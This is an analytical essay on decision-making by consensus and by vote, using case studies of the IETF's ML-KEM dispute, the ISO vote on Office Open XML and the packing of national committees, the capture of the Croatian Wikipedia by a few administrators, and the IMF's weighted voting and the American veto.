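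In May, the chairs had already defended their decision on the companion document by citing support of almost four to one. Under an IETF rule from 1998, 51 per cent of a working group is not rough consensus and 99 per cent is better than rough, and the chairs reasoned that their figure fell in between. Bernstein reads the same rule as implying a threshold of about 95 per cent. On either reading, a chair who relies on the percentage is holding a supermajority vote without a list of voters, which the IETF's founding principles were meant to avoid.

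Better reasons from the chairs would not have ended the disagreement. Nobody disputes that using two methods protects against the failure of one. People disagree about whether this is reason enough to withhold instructions for using one alone, and that depends on how much risk they will accept. Recent events don't settle it either. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the family of methods to which ML-KEM belongs, though the results do not break ML-KEM. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that, two days later, American agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, but did not name it. Surprises in both kinds of cryptography are a good argument for using the hybrid, but a weaker argument against publishing a document that does not recommend the alternative.

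Ivezic considers the group's decision defensible but faults the way the chairs counted, and this judgment is fair. The chairs may well have been right to discount many of the objections, but neither an outsider nor an appeals body can easily check this without the chairs' reasoning.

### Why most documents get through

Few IETF documents cause this much trouble, and in most years only a handful of appeals reach the IESG. Far fewer people take part in working group decisions than subscribe to the mailing lists. Hundreds of people follow the TLS list, but only about 30 gave an opinion on adopting one of its most controversial drafts. In a group of that size, participants can read every argument and the chair can follow up each objection. Chairs also settle meeting times and most questions of wording without seeking consensus, so the group can concentrate on technical questions.

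Because adopting IETF standards is voluntary, members expect little harm, in Buchanan and Tullock's terms, from decisions they disagree with, so they can accept a rule well short of unanimity. An engineer who loses an argument can keep using the older protocol or take the idea elsewhere. In 2018, the TLS working group found no consensus to adopt a proposal that banks and other large firms wanted, which would have let companies decrypt traffic inside their own data centres. The European standards body ETSI published its own version later that year.

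Programmers can also settle many disputes by building what the draft describes. When browser makers tested early versions of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, some connections failed because older network equipment did not recognise the new format. The group changed the format so that more connections would get through, and no chair had to decide whose prediction was more convincing. The IETF's highest grade of standard requires at least two independent implementations that work together, although most RFCs never reach it.

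Testing could not settle the ML-KEM dispute, because working code existed for both options and no trial can show that a method will still be secure in 20 years. Voluntary adoption was also less reassuring. Software makers can ignore the document, but the people whose traffic they encrypt may not know which method protects it, and a large government buyer can require its suppliers to use an optional method. Lange expected readers to take any RFC as an endorsement, and Ivezic agrees that purchasing officers tend to stop reading at the letters "RFC", before they reach the registry entry marked N.

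## The ISO vote on Microsoft's document format, 2007–2008

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) counts votes, which the IETF refuses to do. Each country gets only one vote, so a company cannot win just by sending more employees. In 2007 ISO's members rejected Office Open XML, the format in which Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint save files, and in 2008 they approved it. Opponents accused Microsoft of packing the national committees that decide how each country votes.

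A rival format, OpenDocument, had been an ISO standard since 2006, and some governments wanted to buy only software that used recognised standards. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* mentions a Russian plan to require such software in all government contracts. Without ISO approval for its own format, Microsoft risked losing these governments as customers.

### Who could vote at each stage

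ISO's members are national standards institutes, called national bodies. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on information technology called JTC 1. A country can join JTC 1 as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observing member.

JTC 1's fast track lets certain outside organisations submit a finished standard. Microsoft gave its specification, more than 6,000 pages long, to the industry association Ecma International, which submitted it in December 2006. The national bodies had one month to review it and then five months to vote.

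Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) sets out the two tests a fast-track standard has to pass. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies may be against. Neither test counts abstentions. A participating member has more influence than an observer because its vote counts in both tests.

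National bodies from 104 countries could vote in the ballot that closed on 2 September 2007, and 41 of them were participating members. Only the 87 that returned a ballot, even to abstain, could send delegates to the meeting that dealt with their comments. The same 87 then had 30 days to change their votes, whether or not they had attended. According to *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* (Brown, 2007), each country kept its 2 September status, so none could gain influence over the final count by upgrading later.

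ISO let each country decide its position in its own way. In the United States, the executive board of a standards committee, which included the government agency NIST, cast the vote. In Sweden, a company could join the national committee by paying a fee. A commenter on *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007), a blog post by Updegrove, a lawyer who opposed the format, says that everyone on the Dutch committee except Microsoft wanted to vote no, and that Microsoft's objection forced the country to abstain.

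### From rejection to approval

The proposal failed both tests in September 2007. Of the 32 participating members that took a side, 17 supported it, five short of the 22 it needed. It narrowly failed the other test, with 18 of 69 votes against.

Delegates from 32 countries met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with the 3,500 comments, which came to just over 1,000 separate issues after the organisers removed duplicates. Ecma had proposed a response to each. *Showdown in Geneva* (Updegrove, 2008) reports that the delegates discussed and voted on 63 responses individually and adopted another 126 minor corrections. They settled the remaining 900 or so in a single written ballot, without discussion.

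In that ballot, a delegation could vote on any item separately and choose a default vote for the rest. By Updegrove's count, six delegations approved by default, four disapproved, 18 abstained and four refused to vote. Among participating members alone, the default votes were tied four to four, and Updegrove argued that only their votes should have counted. Brown, who chaired the meeting, had announced months earlier that everyone present would vote. He replied that Updegrove's account contained "surprising inaccuracies" about the vote and the rules. The count of default votes can mislead, since a delegation that abstained by default might have approved hundreds of items individually.

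The delegates had no time to examine most of the changes. The head of the American delegation, Frank Farance, told Updegrove that almost every change they did discuss had needed revision. The United States, which had voted for the format in September, disapproved by default the changes that the delegates had not discussed.

Over the next 30 days, 23 of the 87 national bodies changed their votes. Electronic Frontier Finland (2008), a digital rights group that opposed the format, counted nine countries that moved from no to yes, seven that moved from abstention to yes, and six that withdrew their support. The proposal now passed both tests, and ISO (2008) attributed the result to the revisions in the text.

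| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All national bodies against | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa complained that the Geneva meeting had decided most issues by "blanket voting", and that national bodies had still not received the final text, which was due a month after the meeting. National bodies had therefore made their final decisions without seeing the complete standard. The heads of ISO and the IEC advised rejecting the appeals because JTC 1 had followed its rules, as Updegrove's *ISO TMB Recommends Rejection of OOXML Appeals* reports. An appeal could go further only with support from two-thirds of the members of the two organisations' management boards. None of the appeals received it,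 according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Microsoft Succeeds* (2008), and in August 2008 ISO and the IEC cleared the standard for publication.

### Recruits in Sweden and Italy

The best evidence of packing comes from Sweden, where more than 20 companies joined the national committee shortly before its vote in August 2007. Many were Microsoft partners that had taken no part in earlier discussions. The committee voted 25 to 6 in favour, with three abstentions. Without the newcomers, there would have been at most four votes in favour, so they almost certainly changed the result.

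A leaked memo showed that a Microsoft employee had offered partners "marketing support" and other help in return for joining. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) puts the joining fee at $2,500. According to EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007), Microsoft admitted that the employee's messages to two companies had broken its policy. The Swedish institute annulled the vote, but only because one company had voted twice; its rules allowed companies to join at the last moment to swing a vote. Sweden abstained, so the recruits did not win Microsoft a vote, though they may have prevented a vote against the format.

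Italy's committee had five members, including Microsoft and its rivals IBM and HP, until mid-May 2007, and then grew to 83. According to an account quoted in Moody's *Microsoft, OOXML and the ISO*, most of those who supported the format without reservation were Microsoft's business partners. There is no evidence like the Swedish memo of what Microsoft offered them, if anything. Portugal's committee turned away Sun Microsystems, a backer of OpenDocument, reportedly because the meeting room had no empty chairs. Rick Jelliffe, an XML expert who had done some paid work for Microsoft, replied in a comment on Updegrove's post that the American companies had applied too late.

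Microsoft did not deny recruiting. Tom Robertson, its general manager for standards, compared the effort to a voter registration drive and said that standards bodies had an "old guard" that needed rejuvenating. This defence is fair where companies had a real interest in the format and had not known about the vote, but it does little to justify offering companies help in return for joining.

Microsoft's opponents also organised. The ODF Alliance's *DIS 29500 "Office Open XML" Fact Sheet* urged national bodies to vote "Disapprove" and not to abstain. New Zealand upgraded its membership of the document subcommittee after lobbying by local open-source supporters, and voted no. But there is no record of opponents filling a committee on the scale seen in Sweden or Italy.

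### Eleven late upgrades

In the two weeks before the ballot closed, eleven countries upgraded from observing to participating membership of JTC 1. Nine of them voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. If they had remained observers, eight of 22 participating members would have voted yes, which is 36 per cent instead of 53. Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, likewise counted 14 votes against among the original 30 participating members.

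The timing and the one-sided voting are suspicious, but they do not show who persuaded these countries to upgrade. Edge says that Microsoft's role is a matter for speculation. Moody thinks the company was probably involved but concedes that the known facts cannot prove it.

The upgrades also did not decide either ballot. The proposal failed in 2007 even with them. By March 2008, two of the eleven, Ecuador and Venezuela, were voting no. Even if the other nine all voted yes, removing all eleven leaves 15 of 21 participating members in favour, or 71 per cent, still enough to pass the first test. The second test would have had the same result, since it counts observers and participating members alike.

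Electronic Frontier Finland also reported that, in 2007, countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to support the format without reservation. This is weak evidence of bribery, because such countries also tend to be poorer and may have had fewer experts to find faults in the 6,000-page specification. The pattern disappeared in 2008, when most of the votes against came from countries with relatively high perceived corruption.

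The second ballot passed because seven participating members changed their votes from no to yes. Without those changes, support would again have been 17 of 32. Some may have been satisfied with the revisions. EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* (2008) reports that critics in other countries complained that national bodies had overruled their own technical experts, and that the European Commission questioned several of these bodies, including Norway's, about alleged irregularities. Microsoft also pressed Indian leaders to change their country's vote, according to a member of the Indian committee quoted by Moody, but India voted no again. The evidence shows that Microsoft packed the Swedish committee, but not that packing produced the international result.

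### The subcommittee that could not reach a quorum

Some of the new members did more harm by not responding to later ballots. SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee responsible for document formats, gained eleven participating members in August and September 2007, bringing it to 38. Becoming a participating member of SC 34 gave a country no extra influence over Office Open XML, because only its status in JTC 1 counted, but the new members raised the number of responses SC 34 needed for a valid ballot. A ballot was void if more than half the participating members failed to respond, though an abstention counted as a response. Ken Holman, who ran the secretariat, told members that he needed 20 responses per ballot (19 would have been enough) and warned week after week that work would "grind to a halt".

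ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) lists only eight responses from 32 members to a ballot that closed on 3 September. The summaries for two October ballots on corrections to existing standards, N 872 and N 874, list 14 and 15 responses from 38 members. All three ballots were void, and SC 34 had to rerun the October ones with a deadline in January. In *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting*, written as he stepped down from leading one of SC 34's working groups, Bryan (2007) blamed members whose only interest was Office Open XML and complained of "standardization by corporation".

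Updegrove argued that the October ballots would have passed without the newcomers. A commenter replied that the September ballot and one of the others would have failed anyway. The September ballot, with only eight responses, certainly would have. In each October ballot, 13 of the 27 older members responded, one short of the 14 needed. That shortfall is uncertain because the records do not show when Turkey joined. If it was also a newcomer, 13 responses from 26 older members would have been enough.

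The newcomers were much less likely to respond than older members, but most of those that didn't respond were older members. Two of the eleven newcomers responded to the second October ballot, compared with 13 of the 27 older members. Jelliffe counted 12 supporters of Office Open XML and nine opponents among the countries that failed to respond to a recent ballot. In *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, Updegrove answered that the countries that had upgraded just before the Office Open XML vote were to blame, but he confused the two committees. He assumed that Ecuador, Jamaica and Uruguay had responded to SC 34's ballot because they were not on Jelliffe's list, but they were not participating members of SC 34. None of the other eight countries on Updegrove's list responded to either October ballot.

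SC 34 reran the first void ballot in November, and it passed with exactly 19 responses, according to the summary for N 907. Five countries responded that had not done so in October, and four of them (China, Kenya, Norway and South Korea) were older members. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *SC 34 Document Register* (2007) shows more ballots passing that month and in December, so the worst of the trouble lasted about two months. The subcommittee still exists, and *SC 34 Business Plan 2025* (Cave, 2025) describes its current work.

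### Waiting periods and other cures

Updegrove considered making countries wait six months after joining or upgrading before they could vote. This would have delayed the eleven upgrades, but it would also shut out a country that discovered late that a standard affected it. A company that planned ahead could get around the rule, since almost nine months passed between Ecma's submission and the end of the ballot. The rule would probably do more good in national committees such as Sweden's, where recruits joined just before the vote.

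A reader suggested limiting a committee's growth to 25 per cent a year. Updegrove objected that this would favour established members just as many developing countries were starting to take part. He proposed cancelling the votes of newcomers who ignored most ballots over the next three months, but the reader pointed out that a standard could then lose its approval after companies had begun to use it.

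Bryan wanted ISO to demote participating members that did not vote. ISO's general rules already allowed this after a reminder, though too slowly to help SC 34 that autumn. Demotion would have restored the quorum without affecting the vote on Office Open XML. Jelliffe preferred to divide SC 34 by subject, so that countries interested only in office documents would not hold up its other work. This would deal with absences among older members as well as newcomers.

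ISO kept the main voting rules, at least at first. Its 2009 directives contained the same two thresholds. According to records kept by OASIS, the consortium behind OpenDocument, France and Finland changed their votes after a resolution meeting in 2010, as countries had in 2008. It is unclear whether any later rule change was a response to this case.

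## Wikipedia: open discussion and the takeover of the Croatian edition

Packing a discussion is even easier on Wikipedia than it was in Sweden's standards committee. Joining is free, nobody has to give a real name, and one person can secretly run several accounts, which editors call sockpuppets. Volunteers write the encyclopedia in more than 300 languages. The editors of each language edition make most of their own rules, choose their own officials and settle disputes by a form of rough consensus. The English edition has worked this way for 25 years, despite many quarrels. But a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to promote far-right accounts of history, as Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) describe in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*.

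### From an edit to a formal closure

Most decisions on Wikipedia involve no discussion. Someone changes an article, and if nobody undoes the change, it stays. If another editor undoes it, the two are supposed to discuss the change on the article's talk page, where anyone can read the discussion and join in.

If that fails, either of them can open a request for comment, which advertises the question to other editors. Requests cover anything from details of a celebrity's life to changes in Wikipedia's policies. After 30 days a program removes the notice, whether or not the question is settled. Any editor who took no part can close the discussion by summarising it and declaring a result, though the closer is usually somebody experienced. The closer is a consensus caller, like a chair at the IETF, but holds no post.

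Closers are supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies and ignore the number of people on each side. Suppose ten editors want an article to call a politician corrupt, and three reply that no reliable source does so. The closer can rule for the three, because policy requires reliable sources. If both sides have good arguments, the closer declares that there is no consensus, and the article usually stays as it was. Numbers still matter in practice. The editor ToBeFree, commenting on Risker's *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026), wrote that consensus-building "often ends up as a vote".

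A request can settle a large question if editors prepare it well. In March 2026 the English edition banned the use of AI language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copyediting and translation. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, report that the final proposal won overwhelming support after months of discussion. The editor who started the draft said that other people had written about two-thirds of it. This suggests that many likely objectors had their say before the request opened.

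Discussion is less effective against editors who harass others or refuse to accept a result. On the English edition, an elected Arbitration Committee deals with them. It rules on conduct and leaves article content to other editors. In a spring 2026 case about the Maghreb, it banned one editor indefinitely and barred two more from the topic, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper.

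Administrators do the everyday enforcement by blocking accounts, deleting pages and locking articles, but their opinions about content are supposed to count no more than anyone else's. In recent years, the English edition has had roughly 40,000 editors making at least five edits a month. It had only 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low, compared with an average of 466 in January 2024 (The Signpost, 2024). A round of elections in autumn 2026 added nine (The Signpost, 2026).

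These elections have a defence against packing. According to Wikipedia's *Administrator elections/October 2024*, candidates needed support from 70 per cent of the voters who took a side. Three stewards from outside the English edition, volunteers with powers across all editions, checked the ballots for sockpuppets.

### Why a third of requests went unresolved

Closing a long discussion is unpaid work, and often nobody does it. The fullest study of the problem uses 7,316 requests for comment on the English edition from 2011 to 2017, a dataset that Im (2018) published as *rfc.sql*. Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, about 57 per cent of the requests ended in a formal closure. Roughly another tenth ended informally because nearly everyone agreed, and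 the notices for the remaining third expired with nothing settled.

The closers blamed unclear or deliberately slanted questions in some requests. In others, they said, a few participants bickered at such length that nobody else wanted to read or judge the thread. They also said obscure subjects attracted too little interest from outsiders. Zhang added that there were too few closers, especially for long and consequential disputes.

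Im and colleagues then trained a program to predict which requests would go stale, using more than 60 features of the text, the article and the participants. The more informative features included the length of the discussion, the number of people and replies, the participants' experience, and how rude the comments were. The program's predictions a week after a request opened were right 75 per cent of the time. Predicting success for every request in the sample would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, so the improvement looks modest. The results don't show that rudeness causes failure, since a hard question can produce both.

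A third is a high failure rate, but editors had already failed to settle these disputes on a talk page. A stale request may also do little harm if the participants have lost interest or found a compromise elsewhere. It does more harm when editors are waiting for a ruling before they resume work on the article.

The figures are almost a decade old, and there seems to be no comparable count of closures since. Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ* reports that editors were opening about two requests a day in 2024, down from three before 2021. Between five and 20 people typically take part, though very occasionally several hundred do. Like the IETF, Wikipedia is a large organisation that makes most of its decisions in small groups of whoever is interested.

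Long discussions can be made easier to read. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) describes Wikum, a tool Zhang built that lets people summarize a long thread piece by piece, each picking up where the last left off. In a laboratory test, groups finished all the summaries they wrote with Wikum but none of those they wrote in an ordinary shared document.

### Michels's iron law

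Even with better tools, a system like this gives a lot of influence to the few people with time and patience for it. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued, mainly from the example of Germany's Social Democrats, that any large organisation, even a party devoted to equality, ends up ruled by a few. He reasoned that a large party needs people to run it full time, and that they acquire skills and contacts that ordinary members lack and come to care about keeping their posts. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. Freeman later found informal elites in groups without official posts.

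Many people hoped that wikis would escape the iron law of oligarchy, because anyone can contribute and taking part takes little effort. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the complete records of 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, where people mostly write about games, television and other hobbies. As the number of contributors grew, wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators. Administrators also edited the pages that set out the rules more, and more often undid the work of experienced contributors who held no post. Kharazian and colleagues cite the study as showing that early leaders consolidate power in most large projects.

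The measures are indirect, because a wiki with enough administrators has less reason to appoint another, and editors may undo an edit simply because it was bad. The study therefore shows that power became more concentrated, but not that anyone captured the wikis. None of the 683 wikis was a Wikipedia edition.

Editors have reported takeovers on smaller editions of Wikipedia, not on the English edition, which is the largest. English Wikipedia has about one active administrator for every 100 active editors, which Michels would have recognised as an oligarchy. But a faction would have to win over or outnumber hundreds of administrators to control it, while on a small edition it might face only a handful. Growth can concentrate power in a smaller share of the members while making it harder for any one clique to hold all of it.

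### How a few administrators took over

The Croatian edition opened in 2003, and by 2007 its founders had mostly left and new administrators had replaced them. A founder of the Serbian edition told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators' leader cared less about building an encyclopedia than about the cohesion of an inner group. For a time this leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, an official who can appoint and remove administrators. Other contributors could get an administrative post only if they knew the right people.

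A second administrator set up private channels for the group on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward, he installed friends as administrators and two allies as checkusers, who can see the technical data behind accounts so that they can catch sockpuppets. One of these checkusers later fabricated data to clear him during an investigation. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. The Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* adds that the group used them to make its policies look popular.

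Officially, the edition still worked by open discussion, but a former editor described how the group settled its position in private and then presented it to everyone else as the agreed solution. People who kept objecting risked a block. A group that can block objectors can get consensus whenever it likes, even if a closer weighs the arguments, because the people with the best arguments may no longer be able to post them.

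The group blocked editors on pretexts. One administrator cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Critics were accused of being bots. When another editor added material on LGBT subjects, administrators watching the log of recent changes kept deleting it over points of language and style. The edition had no policy on when to block people and no set procedure for removing an administrator, so a blocked editor could only hope that another administrator would step in. One interviewee compared the administrators to medieval lords and everyone else to serfs.

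The takeover changed the articles. The Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia during the Second World War, ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac, where they murdered Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave the low death tolls claimed by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as the work of professional historians. Elsewhere, the Croatian edition played down the convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s.

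### How outside editors removed them

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that editors had complained since about 2007 and journalists since 2010. In 2013 critics opened a request for comment on Meta, the site where editors from all the editions discuss common business, but it did not dislodge the group. According to the later assessment by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, the administrators answered such complaints by pointing to faults elsewhere, treating settled facts as matters of opinion, and discrediting or bullying the people who complained.

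These tactics worked partly because nobody outside the edition had a clear duty to act. Each edition governs itself, and the Foundation rarely intervened in content. Most editors elsewhere could not read Croatian, so they had to rely on others to tell them what the articles said. Within the edition, the people who would normally have investigated an abusive administrator owed their positions to the group.

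In November 2020, a request for comment on Meta ended in a ban from every Wikimedia site for Kubura, the administrator whom Smallbones identifies as the group's leader. Blablubbs, an editor who joined in partly because of the whitewashing of history and partly because of the crackdown on dissent, said that Kubura had an "army of socks". The sockpuppetry charge may have finally made the case winnable, since outsiders could judge it without taking a position on Croatian history. Volunteers also removed many of the other administrators. Disaffected editors began to return, and the new administrators started writing down rules on administrators' conduct. One long-standing editor said he could now write about minority languages in Croatia, which would have been impossible before.

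### Why the Serbian edition held out

The Foundation's 2021 assessment, written by an anonymous outside expert, traced the takeover to the 2003 decision to set up separate national editions when a single Serbo-Croatian edition already existed. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers can understand each other, though some Croatian and Serbian speakers reject the idea that they share a language. Separate editions let people sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost opponents who might have corrected its bias.

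The split alone cannot explain the takeover, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions separated too. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared the editions and concluded that three conditions together gave the Croatian group its opportunity.

The first was the edition's value as a target. The Croatian and Serbian editions each had a large audience that cared about national history. The Serbo-Croatian one had few readers for its size, and editors described it as a refuge for people tired of nationalist disputes.

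| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Readers' devices per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The second condition was limited early access to official posts. In the Serbian edition, by contrast, one founder made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two a bureaucrat. This spread the posts among people who disagreed, although the policy seems to make it easy for one faction to pack them. One editor put the split between liberals and right-wingers at about 50-50, so neither side could purge the other.

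The third was a preference for personal relationships over formal organisation. The Serbian edition had rules for blocking users and removing administrators. Voters in its elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made it harder to bring in sockpuppets. Its editors also founded a local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, whose public work would have made a takeover harder to hide.

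Kharazian and colleagues based this account on 15 interviews in 2022. Five interviewees came from the Croatian edition, four from the Serbian one and one from the English one, and the other five worked across editions. None of the researchers spoke Croatian or Serbian fluently, so they held the interviews in English and used machine translation to check the results against discussions on the two editions. They wrote to two former administrators who had reportedly played key roles in the takeover, but neither replied. The account of the group's motives therefore comes largely from its opponents, who already knew the outcome when they were interviewed.

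With four editions and three conditions, many other explanations would fit the facts equally well. The Serbian edition had nearly twice as many active editors, which alone might have protected it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Kharazian and colleagues examined the Croatian page on administrators as it stood in June 2021, after the group had been in charge for a decade. Administrators with unlimited power have no reason to write rules against it, so the missing rules may be a result of the takeover as well as a cause. Early access to posts is the more convincing of the two organisational conditions, because the editions differed on it before the group took over.

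The Serbian edition also looks less like a success than it did in 2022. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia sites. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that three more administrators then gave up their powers. The Serbian magazines *Vreme* and *Radar* had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but an experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost that the six had no apparent connection to each other and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The bans raise doubts about how long the early openness lasted, though they don't prove a takeover. By then the edition had ten active administrators for 704,000 articles.

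### What the Foundation has changed since 2021

The assessment recommended that the Croatian editors keep rebuilding their local institutions, with outside help if needed, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and consider merging the editions back into one. A merger would address the cause the assessment identified, but the editions remain separate, and national feeling makes a merger unlikely. The assessment also warned that nationalists could recapture the Croatian edition, and that the failure of the requests on Meta exposed a wider weakness in how Wikipedia governs itself. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

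Other editions have had similar trouble. Editors on the Azerbaijani edition complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and articles that rewrote the history of the Armenian genocide. Their request on Meta closed in 2019 after one administrator was removed, and a steward acknowledged that this had not solved the problem. In September 2021, the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users and removed administrator access or other privileges from 12 more after a report of threats against users in Hong Kong, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Unlike the Croatian case, this one involved alleged physical violence and possible state pressure.

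Wikipedia now has an elected committee that handles large disputes on small editions and enforces a code of conduct covering every edition. The Croatian critics had no such body. The committee had trouble filling its seats. In one 2024 election, only one of 18 candidates reached the required 60 per cent support, which brought the committee to eight of its 16 members, just enough for a quorum, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2024).

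The Foundation has also become more involved in editorial questions. UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025) reports that the Foundation set up a working group in March 2025 to standardise neutrality policies across 342 editions. Risker describes the result as a short policy for small editions that lack the time or experience to write their own. It requires articles to reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources, and it does not allow a consensus of editors to override neutrality. Editors discussed the proposal until mid-July 2026, and it is unclear whether they have adopted it.

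A common text would give critics on a small edition something to cite, and would stop local administrators from claiming that their community had agreed to a different standard. Even with one, the Croatian group could have called their articles neutral and blocked anyone who disagreed, so someone from outside still has to read the articles and decide who is right.

The Foundation can do that much faster than volunteers, but editors have few ways to check its decisions. Editors debated Kubura's ban in public, and the assessment followed about seven months later. The Foundation, as usual, gave no public reasons for the Serbian bans, and Wikimedia Serbia told *Vreme* that it knew nothing about how they came about. Secrecy can protect people who report harassment, but it also means that the remaining Serbian editors cannot tell which conduct to avoid or whether the Foundation banned the right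 people.

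## The International Monetary Fund: consensus backed by weighted votes

The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives some of the 191 member countries far more votes than others, whereas the administrators who took over the Croatian Wikipedia had no written right to more influence than other editors. The Fund lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. Its board rarely votes, but everyone present knows roughly how a vote would go.

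### The sense of the meeting

Each member pays the IMF a subscription called its quota, which loosely reflects the size of its economy. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. The IMF also gives every member the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 per cent of the total. Ethiopia, for example, has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, as Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Its quota accounts for 3,007 votes and the other 1,452 are basic votes, which raise its share of the total from 0.06 to 0.09 per cent. The United States gets the same 1,452 basic votes on top of about 830,000 quota votes.

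An executive board of 25 directors makes most of the decisions. The United States, Japan, China and a few other large members each have their own director. The rest share directors, who must cast all their countries' votes as a block. In 2008, 23 mostly French-speaking African countries shared a director with 1.41 per cent of the votes, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. The Express Tribune's *IMF agrees funding boost, extra Africa board seat* reports that members have since added a third director for sub-Saharan Africa. This gave African governments another speaker on the board without increasing their share of the votes.

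Since 1946 the chair has normally declared the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. Quaker clerks use the same phrase, but the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* defines it by voting strength, as a position backed by directors with enough votes to carry it if there were a vote. A written summary then uses set terms to report how many directors were on each side, without naming the dissenters. "Some" means five or six, and "many" means ten to 15. "Directors" with no qualifier means that the required majority is comfortable and that all or almost all of the board can go along with the position.

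A director who represents 23 countries at the Fund can maintain an objection and still lose, unlike a member of the World Trade Organization. In practice, the board therefore works by weighted majority, with a chair who tries to make the majority as wide as possible. This lets 191 governments agree on a loan within days during a financial crisis.

The ministers' committee that advises the Fund takes no formal votes and comes closer to real consensus. Before its meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, the United States pressed the other members to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in the closing statement. The text that all members accepted referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026). But little depended on the wording, so the episode doesn't show who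 would prevail in an argument over money.

### The American veto

A simple majority of the votes cast is enough to approve a loan. Changing quotas or amending the treaty requires 85 per cent of all votes, and an amendment also needs the support of three-fifths of the members. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it can veto any of these changes even if the other 190 members support it. Other countries can also block them if they hold more than 15 per cent together. Japan and China have about 12 per cent between them, so they would need a partner such as Germany.

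The sixteenth review of quotas, the latest to be completed, shows how the veto works in practice. In December 2023, governors representing nearly 93 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota (The Business Standard, *IMF governors approve 50% increase in lending resources with no shareholding changes*). Because all quotas would grow in proportion, no member's share would change, although many countries had demanded a redistribution. Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* calls the decision "not unanimous".

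The increase takes effect only after members with 85 per cent of the quotas have consented in writing. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists 132 members that had consented by late October 2025, with 72.78 per cent of the quotas. The United States, which holds about 17.4 per cent, had not. Its consent alone would have taken the total past 85 per cent. Without it, the total would have stayed below 85 per cent even if the other 58 remaining members had all consented.

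The board later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that a month before the deadline, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government was still working to get approval from Congress. It is unclear whether the board has since extended the deadline again, as it had each time before.

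Congress also held up the previous reforms, which the governors approved in December 2010 but which took effect only in January 2016. That delay mattered more because those reforms gave emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The present increase would mainly replace money the Fund already borrows from its members, and the Fund's staff considered its resources adequate in 2025.

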